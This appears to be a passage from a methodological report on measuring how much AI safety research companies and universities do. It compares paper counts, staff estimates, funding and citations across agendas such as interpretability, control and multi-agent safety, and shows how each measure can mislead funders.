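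| Unlearning (making a model forget dangerous knowledge) | 0 | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Control | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The error had hidden almost a quarter of the papers, and it affected some categories more than others. Human feedback gained ten papers and interpretability gained two, so interpretability's share fell from 28% to 24%. The first version listed unlearning as one of three approaches with no company papers, but the corrected count includes two. Because the categories are so small, one bug can change whether a subject looks neglected.

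The largest category is also the hardest to interpret. It includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Companies already use this technique because it makes chatbots more helpful. The category also includes debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Debate is a speculative method for supervising systems that people can't check directly. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on techniques that were ready to use, so the category's 39% share probably includes much less scalable oversight than a funder might assume.

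The two zeros also aren't equally reliable. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their zero for multi-agent safety, the study of risks from AI systems interacting with one another, understates what companies were doing. DeepMind had a team called "Game Theory and Multi-Agent", and its researchers had helped to build Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI systems. The search missed work like this because the first author worked elsewhere, DeepMind's website didn't link to the paper, or the title, such as "Melting Pot 2.0", contained none of the search terms. The zero for control is easier to believe, because the paper that introduced the agenda came out only seven months before the period ended.

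Delaney and colleagues nevertheless named multi-agent safety, model organisms and safety by design as three areas that might progress slowly without outside support. In *AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, Delaney and Guest later urged governments and philanthropists to fill the gaps. They based this recommendation on the paper counts and, to allow for unpublished work, on whether companies had reasons to do each kind of research, such as a better reputation, compliance with regulation or a more useful product. Reputation and regulation gave companies little reason to work on multi-agent safety, because it is hard to say who is to blame when several companies' systems cause an accident together.

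A company may have a reason to do research but not to publish it. It has to tell people about its safety work to improve its reputation, but it can make its product more useful without telling anyone. So counting papers may miss the most research in areas where that research improves the product. Similarly, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to pursue research on honest AI more, but perhaps not to publish it.

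### Which documents count as papers

Critics of the study commented on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a LessWrong post that linked to it. Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at DeepMind, wrote that the data missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability output from the period. He listed three missing papers and two more that would qualify if interpretability were defined as broadly as human feedback. In his view, the human feedback category included almost any paper on training a model further that mentioned aligning it.

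He also listed two Alignment Forum posts. One was a progress update from DeepMind's interpretability team, and the other described an attempt to work out how a model recalls facts. He considered them comparable to Anthropic's "Circuits Updates", informal notes from its interpretability researchers that the study had counted as papers.

Delaney replied that most of the missing papers hadn't turned up in either search, because their titles lacked the keywords and DeepMind's website didn't link to them. He agreed that this was a limitation but declined to add the papers, since that would be ad hoc and would treat the companies inconsistently. Anthropic called the Circuits Updates papers on its website, and he preferred to let each company decide what counted as a paper.

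Delaney applies the same rule to every company, but a company that calls its research notes papers gets a higher count than one that posts similar notes on a forum. In the first version of the study, Anthropic had written 12 of the 17 interpretability papers. Assuming that the correction only added papers, it had written 12 to 14 of the final 19, or 63–74%. Including the seven items on Conmy's list would lower its share to 46–54%. Anthropic would still have published more interpretability research than either of the other two companies, but its lead would look less distinctive.

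Delaney was right not to add papers for one company just because one of its employees had complained, but he could have used Conmy's list to estimate recall. If researchers at all three companies had supplied lists of their own work, the study could have reported what fraction of each list its searches found and corrected each company's count separately.

### Research that companies keep back

Some safety research is never published, even on a website. Delaney and colleagues suggest that a company might withhold a safety technique that also makes models more capable, because competitors could use it and foreign governments might be interested in it. They add that researchers may not want the trouble of writing a paper.

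Companies have more reason to withhold some kinds of safety research than others. Delaney and colleagues think that interpretability research is relatively unproblematic to publish, while robustness research, which studies how to resist attacks, might help attackers. If the companies published 90% of their interpretability research and 45% of their robustness research, the 19 interpretability papers would represent about 21 pieces of work and the 10 robustness papers about 22. Robustness would then be the slightly larger agenda, despite having about half as many papers.

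The more recent evidence that AI companies withhold research is suggestive but limited. Apart from the Financial Times report on Google DeepMind's tougher internal review and six-month embargo, most of it is second-hand. Lennart Finke, who wrote *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* in January 2026, reports that safety researchers he knows at DeepMind find it harder than before to get resources or permission to publish.

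In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found that the number of public papers on generative AI fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at DeepMind. Citing the same Financial Times report, they suggest that DeepMind may be deliberately publishing less for competitive reasons. They add that it has moved from pure research towards building its Gemini products.

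But in the same data, papers also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which have no chatbot to protect. Generative AI was growing quickly in 2024, so the fall at three leading universities probably means that the database hadn't yet recorded all of that year's papers. Only the extent to which DeepMind's papers fell more than the universities' is evidence about DeepMind, and that difference could be due to a stricter publication policy or a change in what the staff work on.

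Companies seem to hold back research on making their models more capable much more often than safety research. A reader of *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* objected that the leading companies don't publish most of their work on language models' capabilities. Finke replied that he would have expected at least the successful results to appear after about six months. The reader answered that the companies rarely share research that improves their best models, although many still publish commercially useful safety research. If the reader is right, safety's share of a company's publications is a poor guide to its share of the work. The published share depends on how much of each kind of research the company releases:

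> published safety share = *s* × *a* / [*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*]

Here *s* is safety's true share of the company's research, *a* is the fraction of its safety research that it publishes, and *b* is the fraction of its other research that it publishes. The table applies this to an invented company that finishes 100 pieces of research a year, 10 of them on safety.

| | Safety | Everything else | Safety share |
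|---|---|---|---|
| Research finished | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Published, if the company releases 60% of its safety work and 20% of the rest | 6 | 18 | 25% |
| Published, after it cuts the 20% to 10% | 6 | 9 | 40% |

Publishing less about its other research raised the company's apparent commitment to safety from 25% to 40%, although nobody changed jobs.

### One company over time

Comparing a company with its own past should be more reliable than comparing it with a rival, because many of its publishing habits stay the same. To do this, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. He gave each title to Gemini 3 Flash, which estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. He rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each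 company to show how the share of safety work changed over time.

The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Finke called Anthropic's decline very robust and the biggest surprise in the data. He concluded that the company's reputation for safety came mostly from around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it equal to OpenAI.

This conclusion is too strong because, as one of his readers pointed out, Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts only on a separate site for its alignment researchers, which Finke's program didn't visit. If Anthropic has been moving safety posts there over time, safety's share of the posts on its main site will fall even if its research doesn't change. Suppose a company publishes 8 safety posts and 4 others in one year, and 24 safety posts and 12 others two years later. Safety makes up 67% of its output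 in both years. If half of the later safety posts go to a second site, the main site has 12 of each, and safety's share there falls to 50%.

Finke accepted the criticism, said he would probably need to make a second version, and released Gemini's labels so that others could check them. He had already suggested another innocent explanation in his original post, that the part of Anthropic that makes products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, had started to publish more. Neither explanation rules out a real decline.

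The yearly counts are also small. Anthropic's 86 posts average 17 a year, and OpenAI's average six. A share of 50% measured from 17 posts has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points either way. Rounding adds some noise too, because ten posts that each had a 40% chance of being about safety would count as zero safety posts instead of four.

For tracking one company over time, the number of safety publications is a better measure than their share of everything the company publishes, because the share also depends on how much capabilities research and how many product announcements it releases. The analyst still has to include every site where the company publishes safety work and treat a change in publication policy as a break in the series.

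### One company against another

Differences between companies are harder to interpret, because publishing habits that stay fairly constant within one company can vary a lot between companies. DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, as one of Finke's readers objected, and has no commercial reason to hide most of it. If the invented company in the table also published 60 papers on subjects such as biology, its safety share would fall from 40% to 8% without any change in the number of people working on safety or on language models.

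Finke could reduce this problem with his existing labels. Dividing safety outputs by the total for safety and capabilities, leaving out "other", would exclude much of DeepMind's science. The ratio would still miss capabilities research that companies don't publish, and the three companies may withhold different fractions of it.

Even counts of safety work alone rank the companies differently. DeepMind researchers had about twice as many safety papers as Anthropic researchers at the three main machine-learning conferences. But Arb Research's 2025 review, which includes blog posts, lists 21 outputs in its section on Anthropic, 14 for DeepMind, 13 for OpenAI and 6 for Meta. DeepMind's output relative to Anthropic's is therefore about three times as high in the conference count as in the review. Some of that difference comes from the years covered, since Anthropic was founded only in 2021, and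 the review lists further company work under individual agendas. Still, a gap of less than about threefold between two companies could easily come from where they publish.

Strauss and colleagues found no papers from Anthropic in OpenAlex, one of ETO's sources. Anthropic's researchers post papers on arXiv, which OpenAlex mostly covers, so the database has probably failed to link those papers to the company. This may help explain why Anthropic is missing from ETO's list of leading companies, although ETO also uses other sources.

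Finke thought the *AI Safety Index* (2026) was already a much better version of his analysis. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and it grades companies instead of counting what they publish. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. None of the areas is research output, and the largest, with ten indicators, is information sharing.

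| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B− |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D− |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D− |

Seven researchers and governance experts decided the rankings from public data and information the companies supplied, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. A company's papers are part of the public evidence, but the overall grade doesn't show how much they contributed, so nobody can work out from a C+ how much research a company did.

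The index's survey can cover unpublished work, which a paper count misses, but only for companies that respond. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, and they received the four lowest scores. They may do the least for safety, or the reviewers may have had the least evidence about them. Missing responses can't fully explain the low scores, since Z.ai scored only 0.01 more than Alibaba and isn't among the companies named as not responding. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework didn't suit its approach of releasing models openly.

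A company doing good safety work in private would therefore do badly on both the index and the paper counts. Both show that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind are far more open about safety than the companies at the bottom of the table, but neither is enough to rank those three.

### Companies against universities

Commenters on the LessWrong post also disagreed about whether most safety research happens outside the companies. One of them, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, thought the study was strong evidence that it does, because the companies had published a tiny number of papers compared with what appeared on arXiv over the same period. He wouldn't have been surprised if outside papers on unlearning alone outnumbered all the companies' papers.

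Comparing company papers with outside papers would require the same definition of safety research for both. Delaney and colleagues counted company papers on unlearning only if they dealt with large-scale risks, which left out papers on making models forget personal data, the original purpose of unlearning. A count of all outside papers on unlearning would include both kinds. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, replied that counting papers wasn't a good strategy, although he agreed that outside research looked competitive with the companies' work and had probably produced more safety progress.

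Strauss and colleagues made the most systematic comparison. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They kept the papers whose titles or abstracts contained words such as "safety", "bias", "testing" and "evaluation", about half the total, and had a language model check them. The model identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories.

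They used fractional counting, splitting each joint paper between institutions according to the number of authors from each. The table shows their counts before and after this adjustment, and the shares calculated from those counts.

| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers, before adjustment | 795 | 383 |
| Other generative AI papers, before adjustment | 6,104 | 2,157 |
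| Safety share | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Safety and reliability papers, split by author | 438 | 255 |
| Other generative AI papers, split by author | 3,140 | 1,272 |
| Safety share | 12.2% | 16.7% |

The rows that Strauss and colleagues label "All Generative AI" must exclude safety papers for the numbers to add up to 9,439. They report adjusted shares of 12% for universities and 16% for companies.

Splitting the papers hardly changes the shares, but it affects the totals. The universities had 2.1 safety papers for every one from the companies before the adjustment and 1.7 after it. How papers are collected can have a similar effect. A reader of Riedel and Deibel's 2020 database noticed that it included a robustness paper with DeepMind co-authors but left out one by the same first author from the same year, which had no DeepMind co-authors and four times as many citations. The database was built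 around lists of organisations, and such lists favour large ones.

The companies' higher share may also reflect how Strauss and colleagues collected the papers. For universities, Google and Microsoft, they took papers from OpenAlex that mentioned terms such as "language model". OpenAlex covered Anthropic and OpenAI poorly, so they added research posts from those two companies' websites and the papers that Delaney and colleagues had found for them. The papers Delaney and colleagues found are all about safety, so any that the website search had missed raised the safety count but not the counts for other topics. DeepMind's forum posts, which Conmy had complained about, are missing here too.

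Anthropic and OpenAI account for only 126 of the 1,527 company papers after the adjustment, but they could explain the whole gap in safety share between companies and universities. If about two thirds of those 126 papers are about safety, the other three companies have the same safety share as the universities. Google supplies 63% of the company papers, so the company average mostly describes Google. Strauss and colleagues also count performance benchmarking and making models helpful as safety research, though companies would do this work for commercial reasons anyway.

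Company papers also receive far more citations, averaging 78 against 22 for university papers. But a single paper can greatly change these figures. OpenAI's staff wrote all of the paper by Ouyang and colleagues on training language models to follow instructions, which had 13,000 citations. The data seem to include only an earlier version with no citations. Including the later version would raise OpenAI's total from 17,709 to about 30,700.

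Differences in subject are more informative than the overall share, because some are large. Company safety research concentrates on alignment and testing models before release, while almost all the recent work on ethics and bias comes from universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched for papers on risks that appear once people are using a product. They found 53 university papers on misinformation (1.5% of university papers) and 8 company papers (0.5% of company papers).

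This could mean that companies neglect misinformation, as Strauss and colleagues argue, or that they study it without publishing. The second explanation would account for the entire gap if companies published their misinformation research at about a third of the rate of their other work. This is plausible, since Strauss and colleagues themselves point out that companies have detailed records of how people use their models, and that publishing what they learn from those records could expose them to lawsuits.

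For some decisions it doesn't matter which explanation is right. A university researcher can't build on a study that a company keeps private, and a regulator can't check it. A funder can therefore treat the eight company papers as a fair measure of what the companies have added to public knowledge about misinformation, but not of how many people are already working on the problem.

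## Checking paper counts against people and money

A company can have many people working on a problem and publish almost nothing about it. Analysts can instead estimate how many staff work on the problem, or how much money and computing power the work uses. These measures capture some effort that papers miss, but the published estimates are rough and cover staff much better than money or computing.

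### Estimating staff

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists organisations that work on AI safety and estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each. McAleese estimates that 604 FTEs do technical research at 67 active organisations, and about 500 more do non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

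McAleese estimated each organisation's headcount by looking at its staff page, LinkedIn and its published work, and then making what he calls "an intuitive guess". His estimates aren't fully independent of paper counts, because an organisation that publishes little will tend to look small in both.

McAleese also fitted a curve to the yearly totals since 2010 and estimated that technical staff grew 21% a year. He assumed that every organisation had always been its current size, so his totals include 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in every year from 2010 onwards. This makes the early totals too high and the growth rate too low. When a reader remembered at most 30 people in the whole field in 2015, McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high.

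The current total is probably too low. Another reader noticed that McAleese's new figures for past years were consistently higher than his old ones, as if he kept finding people who had been in the field for years. The reader suggested that if this pattern continues, the true total could be 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical staff. McAleese replied that some of the increase came from his assumption of constant size.

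McAleese's method also leaves out most people at organisations that aren't known for safety. The AI Safety Research Tracker linked only 16% of the safety papers at 2026 conferences to an organisation on its list. McAleese includes several university groups, but he has probably missed most of the people who wrote the other papers. The Tracker's count of safety papers doubled between 2024 and 2025, while the number of staff on McAleese's curve grew by about a fifth. Papers by people outside the listed organisations probably account for much of the difference.

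### Staff on each agenda

McAleese gives each organisation a single category. The active organisations in his table add up to 190 FTEs in a miscellaneous category, 122 in interpretability, 100 in evaluations, 82 in language-model safety, 11 in AI control, 11 in multi-agent safety and 8 in agent foundations.

All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability, although Arb Research lists 13 safety teams at the company, including one for control. If the 40 were spread evenly over the 13 teams, interpretability would fall to about 85 FTEs and control would rise to about 14. The miscellaneous category could have a larger effect. If 5% of the people in it worked on control, the control total would nearly double.

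Arb Research estimated staff by agenda instead of by organisation, usually as a range. The table compares the two sources. Arb's review divides the field more finely, so every range except control's is the sum of several of its agendas, with "100+" treated as 100.

| Agenda | McAleese's FTEs | Arb Research's FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 | about 380 to 930 |
| Evaluations, without red-teaming | 100 | about 260 to 590 or more |
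| Control | 11 | 5 to 50 |
| Multi-agent safety | 11 | 20 to 25 |
| Agent foundations | 8 | no estimate |

Someone who works on three of the review's agendas may be counted under each, so these sums are probably too high. The 63 agendas with an estimate add up to between 1,100 and 2,900 FTEs. That excludes people who adjust models' behaviour after initial training, a group put at more than 500 "in some sense". Even the lower figure is nearly twice McAleese's total for the whole technical field.

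An estimate as wide as 5 to 50 people can show that control is a smaller field than interpretability, but not whether it is smaller than agent foundations.

### Money and computing power

An analyst can estimate funding by adding up the grants that charities and governments announce and assigning each to a research agenda. The total will miss what companies spend on their own staff and what universities pay in salaries. The analyst must also guess how to split a general grant to an organisation with several agendas.

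According to *Methodology*, Arb Research's team doesn't collate public funding figures, but its review includes a few amounts. The largest is $40 million, which Open Philanthropy offered in a call for proposals across 21 research areas, or about $1.9 million per area. Assuming a researcher costs $200,000 a year, the whole call would pay for 200 researcher-years. The review also mentions more than $1 million from Coefficient Giving for emergent misalignment, and $289,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund to the Center for AI Safety for work on models' values. None of these is a total for the field, and they are too few to rank agendas.

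Money is also a poor guide to the number of people. A company engineer can cost several times as much as a doctoral student, so two agendas with the same budget may have very different numbers of staff.

Computing power is harder still to estimate. In principle, an analyst can work out the cost of a paper's experiments from the size of the models and the number of training runs, but papers often leave out failed runs. Company accounts help little. Arb Research puts DeepMind's 2024 spending at £1.3 billion but notes that this leaves out most of the real cost, such as the computing for Gemini, so the accounts won't show how much computing its safety teams used.

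### Outputs per person

For six agendas, the table divides each agenda's listed outputs by its estimated staff, using figures from Arb Research for the year to November 2025. The results show how much a ranking by papers could differ from a ranking by people.

| Agenda | Listed outputs | Estimated FTEs | Outputs per FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding (mostly work on sparse autoencoders) | 44 | 50–100 | 0.44–0.88 |
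| Reverse engineering (working out a model's internal algorithms) | 33 | 100–200 | 0.17–0.33 |
| Control | 22 | 5–50 | 0.44–4.4 |
| Safeguards (filters and monitors around a model in use) | 6 | 100+ | 0.06 or less |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents and their alignment) | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Pragmatic interpretability (using simple interpretability tools on practical safety problems) | 3 | 30–60 | 0.05–0.10 |

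Safeguards and the learning-theoretic agenda each have six outputs, but safeguards has at least 33 times as many people. A funder who relied on output counts would treat the two as equally crowded, an error of about three points on 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scale. Sparse coding has a third more outputs than reverse engineering but probably about half the staff.

Both inputs are rough. One of the learning-theoretic agenda's six outputs is a LessWrong page that collects posts on the subject. The count of six outputs for safeguards is certainly too low, because the Tracker has 199 safeguards papers from 2019 to 2026. If they follow the same yearly pattern as safety papers in general, about 64 of them appeared in 2025.

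Dividing 64 papers by 100 people wouldn't give the right answer either. The staff estimate probably consists largely of company teams that build defences for products, while most conference papers on safety come from outside the established safety organisations. Output per person is meaningful only if the people counted wrote the papers counted. Without a list of names for each agenda, the table supports the claim that output per person varies by a factor of ten or more, but not an exact figure for any agenda.

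### Why some agendas publish more per person

Research areas with similar staffing estimates can have different paper counts, partly because some experiments cost more than others. Arb Research estimates 10 to 50 full-time equivalents (FTEs) each for emergent misalignment and data filtering, but lists 17 outputs for the first and 4 for the second. Researchers can study emergent misalignment by giving an existing model a little extra training. Data filtering removes dangerous material before a model's main training, so testing it properly usually means training a model from scratch.

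The review's figures suggest that theory produces more outputs per FTE than experiments do. Natural abstractions, one of the theoretical agendas, has 10 outputs from 1 to 10 FTEs. Tests of whether models could help make biological or chemical weapons have 6 outputs from 10 to 50 FTEs. Theorists can post an argument as soon as they have written it, while people who build a biology benchmark need specialists to write and check the questions. If only conference papers counted, the theorists' advantage would probably disappear.

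Paper counts also understate some work. OpenAI now puts much of its public safety work into system cards, the reports of about 60 pages that accompany its models. In a paper count, each card has the same weight as a short post, if it is included at all. Conjecture, a London company, has 10 FTEs in McAleese's table, but Arb Research knew of no public technical safety output from it that year.

### Weighting by authors or citations

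Counting authors instead of papers corrects for some differences in team size. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), the review's web page for that agenda, gives full author lists for its three outputs, which have 8, 5 and 35 authors, or 48 author credits in total. The four papers and posts that the review names under the learning-theoretic agenda have five credits in total. The two agendas have about the same number of outputs, but pragmatic interpretability has about ten times as many author credits, which is at the lower end of the 10 to 20 times that the staff estimates imply.

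Fractional counting wouldn't have helped, because every paper would still count as one in total.

Counting author credits gives someone who ran one experiment for a 35-author paper as much credit as the person who led it for a year. It also counts prolific supervisors many times. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at DeepMind, is an author of at least seven of the review's outputs. Counting each person once fixes the repeated counting, but still gives minor and major contributors equal weight.

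Weighting papers by citations removes some of the clutter from a count, since a funding announcement that the review lists as an output would add almost nothing. But citations also depend on how fast an agenda is growing. Suppose two agendas each publish 10 papers in one year, and every later paper cites five of the 10 from its own agenda. If the first agenda publishes 10 papers the next year, its original papers average 5 citations each. If the second publishes 20, its original papers average 10. Weighting by citations would make the second agenda look twice as large in the first year, though both were the same size.

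### When language models do some of the work

Paper counts are a worse guide to human effort when machines do some of the work. Elazar and Antoniak found that machine-written text on arXiv has increased quickly. Among computer science papers other than reviews and position papers, the share that their commercial detector flagged rose from 2.7% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2025, and the share found by their word-based method rose from 6.2% to 18.9%. They found almost six times as many machine-written papers in this group as machine-written reviews, so arXiv's restriction on reviews leaves most machine-written papers in the count.

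These figures come mainly from titles and abstracts, so they show how common machine-written text is, not how much labour it saved. A researcher may spend a year on experiments and then ask a model to write the abstract. If 23% of an agenda's papers took half the usual human time, 100 papers would represent about as much human effort as 88 used to. If models only polished the final text, the difference would be negligible.

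Machine writing probably affects paper counts more for some agendas than for others. Across arXiv's computer science categories, Elazar and Antoniak found the highest share of machine-written papers in Computers and Society, at 20.2%, compared with 9.9% in Machine Learning. Counts of governance research may therefore include more papers that took less human effort, although arXiv's restriction on reviews lowers these counts.

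Agents can also do part of the research itself. Transluce, an organisation that builds tools for understanding AI systems, has developed an agent that searches for a specified behaviour in advanced models. One output that Arb Research lists for this agenda describes using such agents to automatically jailbreak models, or get past their safety training, which human red-teamers would otherwise have to attempt themselves.

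Using AI agents for safety research could push a paper count in either direction. A team might publish one paper about its agent instead of several about individual attacks, or it might run the agent on every new model and publish the results each time. Headcounts also leave out work done by agents. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, and labels the row "Not counting the AIs".

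### Testing a claim of neglect

Someone who calls an agenda neglected needs evidence that few people work on it, and reasons to think that the problem matters and that more people would help. About three people work on the learning-theoretic agenda. Other researchers may have overlooked it, or they may have examined it and decided that it was unpromising. Similarly, if work on sparse coding shrinks after DeepMind's disappointing results, the low count will partly reflect a considered decision to work on other things.

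A practical test of the claim about effort is whether the ranking holds in at least two corpora, under at least two definitions, and on at least one measure other than papers. The corpora should miss different kinds of work, such as a set of conference papers and a review that includes forum posts.

Control is a good agenda to try this on because its conference count is low. The narrow definition in the table below includes only work the sources label as control. The wide definition adds monitoring and safeguards, since control researchers also try to monitor untrusted models and block harmful actions.

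| Measure | Control, narrow | Control, wide | Scheming and deception | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers in the Tracker, 2019–2026 | 9 | 261 | 34 | 657 |
| Outputs listed by Arb Research | 22 | 45 | 29 | 202 |
| FTEs estimated by Arb Research | 5–50 | 115–250 or more | 70–190 | about 380–930 |
| FTEs estimated by McAleese | 11 | no estimate | no estimate | 122 |

The claim that control receives less effort than interpretability holds in both corpora, under both definitions and on both staff estimates, although the wide staff range has no firm upper limit. The claim that control receives less effort than research on scheming fails, because the wide definition reverses the order in both corpora.

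The claim that control is the smallest agenda also fails. Control ranks below agent foundations in the Tracker but above it in the review, and McAleese's table lists 8 FTEs for agent foundations and 11 for control.

Paper counts can pass the test and still get the size of a gap wrong. Interpretability has 73 times as many papers as control in the Tracker, but only 9 times as many outputs in the review and 11 times as many FTEs in McAleese's table. Control's recent start explains only part of this difference. A funder who used a ratio of 73 instead of 10 would overrate control's neglectedness relative to interpretability by about 1.7 points on 80,000 Hours' scale.
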